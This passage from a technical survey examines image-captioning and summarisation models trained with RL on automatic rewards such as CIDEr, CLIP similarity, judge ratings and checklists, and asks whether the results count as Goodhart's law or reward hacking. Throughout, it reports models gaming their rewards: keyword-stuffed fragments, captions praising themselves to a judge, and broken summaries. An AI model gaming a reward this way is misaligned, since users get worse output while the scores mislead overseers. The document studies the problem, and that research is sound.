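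|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| CIDEr + CLIP-S | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| CLIP-S + grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 | 21.8 |

The CLIP reward doubled R@1, raising it above the 29.5 for human-written captions. But the retrieval model was also a version of CLIP, so this test measured nearly the same thing as the reward.

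A CIDEr score of 11.2 is too low to be explained by captions that include correct details missing from the references. One caption of a street scene ended with "outside a red brick building motion stance p". CLIP had learned to match texts with images but not to judge the quality of sentences, so the model could raise the similarity between caption and image by adding loosely related words.

Cho and colleagues therefore added a grammar check to CLIP. They made faulty captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human-written captions. A small network on top of CLIP's text encoder learned to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was intact, while the text encoder continued to train on matching images and texts. The new reward was $2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g(c)$.

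With this reward, the caption for the street image became a grammatical sentence ending in "on the busy street with a blue sign". None of the reference captions mentioned the sign. R@1 fell from 42.5 to 35.8, so part of the earlier gain in R@1 had come with ungrammatical captions.

Ten annotators compared the corrected model's captions for 50 images with those of the CIDEr-trained model and the cross-entropy model. They preferred the corrected model's captions in 51% of comparisons with the CIDEr-trained model, and the CIDEr-trained model's captions in 31%. Against the cross-entropy model, the split was 49% to 42%. The annotators did not compare captions from the version without the grammar score.

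The extra detail did not come from a larger vocabulary, as Honda and colleagues' count of this model's words showed.

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, also report that CLIP rewards lead to repetitive and ungrammatical captions. To address this, they trained the reward model using captions from a frozen captioning model as examples of poor captions. They report richer captions and shorter fine-tuning than with CIDEr.

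### Picking out one image among a hundred

In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues at Meta and other institutions rewarded captions for distinguishing an image from others. The retrieval rewards of 2018 had this aim too, but their developers combined them with CIDEr. Dessì and colleagues used no reference captions in the fine-tuning. For each image $i$ in a batch $B$ of 100, the reward was

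$$R(c, i) = \log \frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{m(c,j)}},$$

where $m(c, j)$ is CLIP's match between the caption and image $j$. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the right image.

Suppose "a dog on a beach" has a match of 30 with its own photograph and 30 with another beach photograph, and far lower matches with the rest. The reward is $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$. Adding a phrase that raises both matches to 31 leaves the reward unchanged, although plain similarity would count it as an improvement. Adding "wet" might raise the first match to 31 and lower the second to 29, which would increase the reward to −0.13. (These matches are invented for illustration.)

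In a test on Flickr photographs after ten epochs of training, this reward gave a retrieval accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for plain similarity. That advantage is small for a reward that trains for retrieval, and it also looks small next to the differences between the study's experiments. When Dessì and colleagues compared baselines on the same photographs, also after ten epochs, the best accuracy was 97.8%.

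The fine-tuning used REINFORCE, with the average of past rewards as the baseline. Without a baseline, accuracy in that comparison was only 34.3%. The program generated captions greedily during training instead of sampling them, so it did not strictly estimate the gradient of the expected reward.

Dessì and colleagues noticed no repetition or broken grammar, which they attribute to starting from fluent pre-trained models. Pre-training may not be the whole explanation, because Cho and colleagues' model had also learned from human captions first. The very low learning rate and the different reward may also have helped, but Dessì and colleagues did not test them separately.

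The main experiments used ClipCap, which feeds CLIP's image vector into the language model GPT-2. One version was trained on COCO and the other on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images and the descriptions website owners attached to them. The table gives CIDEr scores before and after fine-tuning. Nocaps is a set of photographs for testing captions on new kinds of objects.

| Test images | COCO version, before | After | Web version, before | After |
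|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 108.6 | 105.4 | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | 23.7 | 28.0 | 87.2 | 55.3 |
| Flickr | 41.7 | 44.8 | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| Nocaps, objects not in COCO | 51.7 | 57.1 | 36.6 | 54.0 |

Scores fell on the dataset each model had been trained on and rose on all the others. The fine-tuning seems to have removed phrasing specific to one dataset, such as describing a snowy landscape as a "tourist attraction in the snow". The same fine-tuning lowered the score of CaMEL, a captioning model already trained on CIDEr, from 128.6 to 117.7 on COCO and raised it by less than a point on Flickr.

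The web version's wording became more visual after fine-tuning. The adjectives most typical of its captions then included "red", "green", "blue" and "denim", while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical". CIDEr training had removed colours, among other details. Dessì and colleagues did not count how many different words the models used, so the vocabulary may have shifted without growing.

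They also asked people to pick out the right image from ten similar ones, based on its caption. People succeeded with 47.6% of the fine-tuned web version's captions, 36.2% of its captions from before fine-tuning and 42.8% of the human captions. The human captions were a weak standard because many, such as "digital art selected for the #", made sense only on their original web pages.

This reward can favour a false detail if it helps identify the image. For a picture of a cartoon figure, the fine-tuned model wrote "a drawing of a bird with a pink nose". The figure was not a bird, but the annotator found the right picture from the pink nose.

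A captioning model can also adapt to the particular retrieval model used to train it. When Dessì and colleagues trained with ten deliberately similar images in each batch, retrieval accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.2% on COCO but fell from 83.6% to 82.0% on Conceptual Captions. They suspect that the harder task made the captioning model learn CLIP's quirks.

### From SCST to GRPO

By 2025, many researchers were training captioning models with GRPO, the algorithm for language models that compares several answers to the same problem. For $G$ captions of one image with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it replaces SCST's comparison with the greedy caption by

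$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. This is closer to Luo's variant of SCST, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

With five captions, Luo's difference is 1.25 times the numerator in GRPO. GRPO also divides by $\sigma$, limits how far a probability can change, and usually adds a KL penalty.

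The division matters most when the captions have become similar. If five captions score 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, the best one gets an advantage of 1.58. If they score 1.02, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, it still gets 1.58, although the differences are a tenth as large. With SCST, the updates would shrink along with the differences. GRPO can therefore keep learning from small improvements, but it can also reinforce trivial ones.

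When Liang compared SCST and GRPO with CIDEr as the reward, GRPO scored slightly higher on COCO. On Flickr8k, a much smaller dataset, SCST lowered METEOR from 17.2 to 16.4, while GRPO raised it to 17.5. Liang also reports that SCST runs sometimes collapsed. He expects GRPO to make captions more diverse because it samples several captions per image and has a KL penalty, but he does not measure diversity.

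Researchers still use CIDEr to train smaller, specialised models. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) and *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* both train on CIDEr-D and use the average reward as the baseline, as GRPO does, but don't divide by $\sigma$. *Towards Clinically Faithful Medical Image Captioning via Enhanced Vision-Language Alignment* (2026) does divide by $\sigma$, but its reward combines word overlap with similarity of meaning and the recovery of medical terms.

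*A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders* (2026) describes why a team might still choose CIDEr as the reward. Its captions come from a language model whose wordy style kept n-gram scores low, and changing the prompt did not help enough. SCST on CIDEr made the style fit the references, but in one unstable run CIDEr fell from 0.79 to 0.11.

CLIP similarity is also still used as a reward. *Re³Cap* (2026) tests it with GRPO on large multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. For one older model, LLaVA-1.5, GRPO gave worse results than supervised training on written captions. GRPO gave better results than supervised training when combined with a way to generate captions that the model would not otherwise have sampled, so limited sampling was probably part of the problem.

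### Answering questions from the caption

Large multimodal models write whole paragraphs, for which CIDEr is of little use. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, rewarded a caption for the information a reader could get from it:

1. A large model writes multiple-choice questions about an image, such as the colour of a frisbee.
2. A filter keeps a question only if a smaller model answers it correctly with the image and wrongly without it.
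3. The captioning model samples several captions for the image.
4. A language model that cannot see the image answers the questions from each caption. Its share of correct answers is the reward for GRPO.

The order of the answer options changes each time a question is asked, because language models tend to pick options in certain positions. In a smaller experiment, asking four times instead of once raised the average test score from 47.3 to 48.4.

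The main test measured how well a language model answered questions using the captions. The average score rose from 39.9 for the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to 48.3 after training, the same as for a model with 72 billion parameters. This test closely resembles the reward, so training other multimodal models on the captions gives more independent evidence. Replacing an existing set of captions with the new model's captions for the same images raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7.

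The reward does not measure how well the caption reads. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple later tested the same model (*BalCapRL*, 2026) and found that its captions were about three times as long as the starting model's. It gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA, a benchmark of questions answered from captions, but lost 16.6 on CapArena, where a multimodal model compares captions in pairs. A caption that lists more facts can lead to more correct answers, and a false statement does not lower the reward unless it affects the answer to one of the questions.

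### Judges and checklists

A simpler method is to have a multimodal model rate the caption. Xing and colleagues tested two such models as rewards for comparison. One had learned from short captions and gave them higher scores. During training, the captions shrank until the captioning model wrote only ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioning model learned to add passages unrelated to the image.

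*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reports a third exploit. A judge rated captions from 0 to 10 against a reference, and two smaller models eventually learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. On one dataset, captions from a 3-billion-parameter model beat the untrained model's captions in only 7.8% of comparisons.

Their own method replaces the overall rating with a checklist for each image. Five multimodal models describe the image. A language model then compares these descriptions with a caption from the model being trained and writes yes-or-no criteria for what the caption missed or got wrong, such as whether it mentions the inscription on a cake. Criteria for serious faults count up to three times as much as those for minor ones. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a new caption meets.

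With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward won about 71% of comparisons with the same model without this training on one dataset and 64% on another. It also did better than a model trained on ROUGE, the n-gram score. But when Ye and colleagues tested the published 3-billion-parameter version, it gained only 4.5 points on CapArena and 1.1 on CaptionQA, and lost 0.3 on a measure of correctness and completeness.

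The checklist still depends on consensus. It accepts a detail as true only if at least three of the five models mention it, so a correct observation by one model earns no reward. This weakness is milder than CIDEr's, because the checklist can credit different words for the same fact and does not lower the score for an extra true detail.

### Too short, too long or too vague

Ye and colleagues combined three rewards to prevent these exploits. The first, precision, is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second, recall, is the share of facts in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The third is a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, which counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

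They then removed one part at a time. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All parts | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the language rating | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
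| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without length limits | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

Without the language rating, captions became long lists that did well on two of the three benchmarks. Without the pointing rule, the model filled its captions with fluent comments that barely described the image. Its caption for a picture of three stone blocks, for example, included the phrase "a sense of calm and tranquility". Without length limits, captions became shorter than before training, probably because shorter captions contain fewer mistakes.

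Results also depend on how the rewards are combined. GRPO normally adds them up before comparing captions, so a precise but incomplete caption can get the same total as a complete but imprecise one. When Ye and colleagues combined the rewards this way, the CapArena score fell to −71.8. They did better by comparing the captions on each reward separately and then adding up the results.

The pointing rule in this combination can penalise reasonable inferences about a scene, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. CapArena scores are noisy, since what seems to be the same version scored −12.0 in one comparison and −19.0 in another.

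Other teams have also found that rewards for accuracy produce cautious captions. In *CineCap* (2026), on describing camera work in videos, improvements in accuracy came to dominate the reward and captions became shorter. The team added a bonus for covering more facts, given only if the caption was accurate enough. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that using a judge's overall rating as the reward can sharply reduce invented details but cause captions to omit more facts. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) warns that reporting these two error rates separately can hide the shortcut of saying less.

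This resembles the loss of detail under CIDEr, but adding a detail is now risky because it might be wrong, rather than because the references might lack it. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) tries to counter this with a length budget and a judge model that checks captions against a list of facts and looks for generic sentences.

The main comparisons in *CapRL*, *RubiCap* and *BalCapRL* show that longer captions can contain more correct information. They do not count how many different words the captions use or test whether similar images get similar captions, so they do not show whether the trained models have a wider vocabulary than their starting models.

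### Word overlap as a reward for chat models

While captioning researchers were looking for alternatives to n-grams, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train language models to follow general instructions. The reward for this usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences between responses. BLEU instead compares the response with a reference answer.

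They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people about which of two responses was better. With five reference answers written by strong language models, it agreed in 74.2% of cases, a few points below two large reward models. Always choosing the longer response would have matched people's choices in 65.1% of cases.

They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 instructions. The table shows the average of four benchmarks, all scored by a language model. The last column is for supervised training on the reference answers for the same number of steps.

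| Starting model | Before | BLEU reward | Reward model | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

BLEU was nearly as good a reward as the reward model. The gains did not come from the learning procedure alone, because a random reward raised the first model only to 35.3 and lowered the second to 25.8. However, supervised training did as well as BLEU or better on the two Qwen models, so the results support using good reference answers more strongly than they support reinforcement learning that rewards overlap with them.

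Overlap was adequate only under certain conditions:

- **The references had to be good and of suitable length.** With a weak model's answers as references, BLEU agreed with people in only 60.9% of cases. Training on references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to be very long, left the 7B model at 34.6.
- **The model needed room to improve.** Training on the 1,000 instructions with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave an average of 45.3, while 1,000 easy ones gave 33.4, less than before training.
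- **The starting model had to be capable enough.** Llama first needed supervised training on 50,000 examples.
- **The right answer had to constrain the wording.** BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

The second condition fits earlier experiments in machine translation, where a BLEU reward helped far more on an unfamiliar kind of text than on familiar text. Chang and colleagues also point to translation studies in which such training was unstable or made the output worse. They attribute their own success to stronger starting models, better references and newer algorithms.

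Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each response. Counting ties, they rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Its responses were somewhat more repetitive than those of the model trained with a reward model, but less repetitive than responses after a single pass of supervised training. The two reinforcement-trained models scored about the same on a benchmark of creative tasks.

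None of these tests measures how many different words a model uses or how similar its responses to different instructions are. After BLEU training, however, the two Qwen models began 27% and 52% of their responses, across different instructions, with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained it. Training with the reward model had a similar effect with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight preference from the models' original training. They removed these openings before the human comparison, so the openings did not affect the ratings.

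## How far this is a case of Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now usually quote a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." CIDEr began as a measure and became a target, so training captioning models on it looks like an obvious example.

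Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law depends on which goal CIDEr is taken to stand for. Vedantam and colleagues designed it to measure how well a caption agrees with the way most people describe an image. Researchers then used it to measure caption quality, which is a different goal. Sentence fragments fail by either standard, but a generic caption can describe an image as most people would and still be a poor caption.

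### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal:

- In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest values also picks out lucky errors.
- In the extremal variant, the relationship held in the range people had observed, but optimisation moves outside that range.
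- In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy by a route that does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher changes test scores.
- In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the proxy.

The regressional variant is the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what it predicts when the goal $G$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed and the proxy is $M = G + Z$:

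$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the goal rises by half a point for each extra point of the proxy. The goal improves less than the proxy does, but it never gets worse. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law hardly seems to have been about this.

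In captioning, the obvious random error comes from whether the reference writers happened to choose "couch" or "sofa". A model can't exploit this on the test images because it never sees their references. Its preference for common wording is a systematic bias that recurs across images, so the regressional variant of Goodhart's law explains little of the lost detail.

The extremal variant fits sentence fragments well. Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on captions by people and early captioning systems, few of which presumably broke off just before a noun. Among these captions, the ones that shared more n-grams with the reference captions usually described the image better. Training then produced captions like "a tall building with a clock tower with a", for which more shared n-grams no longer meant a better description. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional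 and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate. Vedantam and colleagues anticipated gaming but missed this form of it.

Generic captions are closer to the causal variant. A high CIDEr score and a useful caption normally both come from recognising what is in the picture. Training can raise the score by improving recognition, which also helps the reader, or by replacing unusual words with common ones, which may not. Both probably happened, since Honda and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that CIDEr training improved the rest of the network.

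The adversarial variant doesn't apply to the captioning model, which has no goals of its own, but it might apply to researchers competing on a leaderboard. Leaving the end-of-sequence token out of the reward raised scores, but Hu and colleagues' survey of published code gives no evidence that anyone left it out to raise scores.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a captioning model's rule for choosing words. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

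$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

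CIDEr is hackable in this sense if human ratings are the true reward, because people rate human captions above machine captions with higher CIDEr scores. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, two rewards always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Almost any automatic caption score would therefore be hackable, including many that would be safe to train on for a while.

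In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition of reward hacking that is more useful here. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

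For captioning, the natural base policy is the model after cross-entropy training. CIDEr training would count as reward hacking if the resulting captions served people worse than the base policy's. A smaller vocabulary alone does not show this unless a wide vocabulary is part of the goal.

### Human ratings before and after training

The best test would have people judge the same model's captions before and after training on CIDEr alone, for both accuracy and useful detail. Each of the available studies lacks part of this test.

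Raters in the study by Liu and colleagues judged the model trained on a mix of overlap scores better than the cross-entropy model. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid "embarrassing" errors, so they counted a caption as a success if a majority of its three raters judged it at least "okay". Their instructions defined an okay caption as one that gets some of the main content right but "is not specific to the image". For a photograph of people playing a video game, the mixed-score model wrote "a group of people standing in a room", which could pass as okay. The study is good evidence that training on overlap scores reduced serious errors, but a loss of specificity could hardly be detected when okay captions counted as successes.

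Luo and colleagues' matching test did measure specificity. After CIDEr training, the attention model's CIDEr score was higher, but people could reliably match slightly fewer of its captions to the right image. This is what reward hacking would look like if the purpose of a caption is to identify its image. But the difference was only about 31 captions in 1,000, which could be chance.

Cho and colleagues' annotators preferred captions from the model trained with CLIP and grammar rewards to those from the CIDEr-trained model, and by a much wider margin than they preferred them to those from the cross-entropy model. This is indirect evidence that they might have preferred cross-entropy captions to CIDEr-trained ones, but they never compared the two, and the test covered only 50 images.

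In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated captions separately for precision (how accurate the caption is) and recall (how much of the important information it covers). Four of the authors rated five captions for each of 500 COCO test images, without knowing which model or person had written them. They scored precision and recall from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the average of the two, minus small penalties for problems such as bad grammar.

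| Captions from | Training | Precision | Recall | Overall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Cross-entropy | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |
| Unified-VLP | CIDEr | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| VinVL-base | CIDEr | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| VinVL-large | CIDEr | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| People | – | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |

The three CIDEr-trained models had higher recall than the cross-entropy model, but they also had newer designs and millions of additional training images. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward or settle whether CIDEr training removes information. It does show that a strong CIDEr-trained model can cover more of an image than a weaker cross-entropy model.

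The comparison with human captions is clearer. Up-Down's captions had almost the same CIDEr score as human captions, but their ratings differed by 0.68 points. VinVL-large's captions scored 30 CIDEr points higher than human captions but were worse on both precision and recall, especially recall. For a photograph of a fire hydrant, the caption "a red fire hydrant spraying water on a street" had a CIDEr score of 205.2 and a recall rating of 3. A human caption that also mentioned the rainbow in the spray had a CIDEr score of 120.5 and a recall rating of 5.

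Kasai and colleagues replaced human captions that scored below 4.0 overall, which affected 13% of the images. This favours the human captions, but probably not enough to explain the result. The discarded captions would have to be about 2.4 points worse on average than their replacements to account for the whole lead over VinVL-large.

### Did the relationship break down?

If Goodhart's original wording applies, CIDEr should have been a better guide to quality before researchers trained on it than afterwards. The evidence for this is weak. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic scores with human judgments of whole captioning systems on COCO and found correlations of 0.43 for CIDEr, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.88 for SPICE. Those systems came from the 2015 challenge, before self-critical training existed, so CIDEr was a mediocre guide from the start.

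By contrast, CIDEr ranked Kasai and colleagues' four models in the same order as the human ratings did. Four models are too few to show that CIDEr had become more reliable, but there was no sign of a collapse in its agreement with human ratings. For individual machine captions, CIDEr's correlation was 0.33 with the overall rating and 0.18 with recall. When human captions were included, these correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.11.

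CIDEr already ranked machine captions above human ones in 2015, before models were trained on it, so training can't have caused that ranking. Training did make the machine captions' lead much larger, and it caused a weakness of the score to show up throughout the captions.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. CIDEr training seems close to the weak form when judged by image-based scores. In Honda and colleagues' comparison, it raised the Transformer's CIDEr score by 15.5 points but its CLIP-Score by only 0.2. The other overlap scores usually rose too, but they use the same reference captions as CIDEr, so they aren't enough to show which form applies.

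Liu and colleagues' ratings are some evidence that the training did some good. It plausibly made captions correct more often but specific less often, and an overall quality score may hide both changes when they roughly cancel out.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

In one case from text summarisation, people measured the goal directly. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) applied Rennie and colleagues' self-critical method to news articles, using ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE common in captioning, as the reward.

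One summarization model was trained with cross-entropy, one with cross-entropy and then ROUGE-L alone, and one on a mixture of the two losses. Five workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for relevance, meaning how well a summary captures the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
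| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest scores, but its summaries were the worst and fell below the cross-entropy model's on both human ratings. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, while the cross-entropy model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

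The mixed loss raised ROUGE and both human ratings, so the reward was useful as long as the model also had to keep predicting human-written text. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) offers a similar explanation, that a model trained on ROUGE may lose what it learned about language from the cross-entropy loss.

The broken summaries are more like the caption fragments than like generic captions. ROUGE-L counts matching words even when there are gaps between them, so broken grammar lowers the score only slightly. CIDEr also counts sequences of up to four words, and an unnatural ending lowers the score when the end-of-sequence token is included. A caption can then score well only by using phrases that people wrote about the image, with the words in the same order. This probably prevents the sharp fall in readability that Paulus and colleagues found,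 but it doesn't prevent the loss of unusual details.

### Curves that rise and fall

The ROUGE experiment compares three finished models, whereas Gao and colleagues traced what happens as optimisation continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses, then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the gold score along the way.

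They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, half the distance at which the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, about 37% of that distance. Past the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n =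 60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the regressional variant alone can't cause a fall. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model and had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

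Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. More optimisation therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, and more data raises the maximum gain only slowly, by about 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula fitted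 the peaks closely, although simple growth with $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

Captioning has not shown the same rise and fall. All four overlap scores improved substantially as Rennie and colleagues trained their best attention model on CIDEr. But the human studies compare finished models, so they can't reveal a peak in between. Wang and Chan used mixed losses to vary the strength of the CIDEr reward in steps, which would suit such a test, but they measured diversity and CIDEr rather than human judgments.

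The curve may be flatter in captioning for several reasons. Self-critical training slows down by itself once most sampled captions match the greedy caption. The highest-scoring captions are also close to sentences that people wrote. A learned reward doesn't tie high scores to human sentences in this way, and Cho and colleagues' model could raise its CLIP similarity with nonsense. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that harm depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. CIDEr may rarely overrate a caption that badly when the end-of-sequence token is counted.

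Gao and colleagues' design also leaves out the gap that matters most for generic captions, the one between the labels and what people really want. They acknowledge this gap but measure only the one between the proxy and the gold model. Even a perfect measure of consensus would favour generic wording, so collecting more references would make CIDEr more precise without closing the gap between the labels and what people want.

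### When a safe caption is good enough

One can object that a plain caption is sometimes better, since an invented detail may do more harm than a missing one. Liu and colleagues had good reason to want fewer embarrassing errors. Human detail isn't always worth copying either. Kasai and colleagues often found subjective words such as "very nice" and "cute" in the COCO captions, and suspect that workers used them to reach the eight-word minimum. So part of the vocabulary gap between people and models is no loss.

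But the COCO instructions also asked for all the important parts of the scene, and unusual details are often important. Kasai and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tennis player celebrating in front of a crowd. All four models described someone holding a racket on a court, which is accurate but misses the point of the picture. Common wording can also be wrong. For a photograph of someone wearing a tie and no shirt, three of the four models added a shirt, including the cross-entropy model, so CIDEr training can't be the only cause of such errors.

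How much this matters depends on how the captions are used. Liu and colleagues list image search, descriptions for blind users and communication with robots. Search needs captions that tell similar images apart, so a generic caption is a defect there. Blind readers can't check a caption against the photograph, which is a reason to avoid doubtful details, but they also can't tell what the caption left out. The raters in these studies could see the images, so their judgments are only indirect evidence of what blind readers need.

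A researcher who knowingly accepts less variety for more accuracy arguably isn't gaming anything. Wang and Chan made that choice explicit in 2019 by plotting accuracy against variety. Before then, and often afterwards, papers reported only overlap scores, so readers couldn't see the loss of variety. Neither definition of reward hacking requires an intention to deceive, though, and disclosing a trade-off doesn't change how well the captions serve their users.

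Nor was all of the loss a necessary price, since Shi and colleagues' entailment weights restored some of the lost vocabulary without lowering CIDEr.
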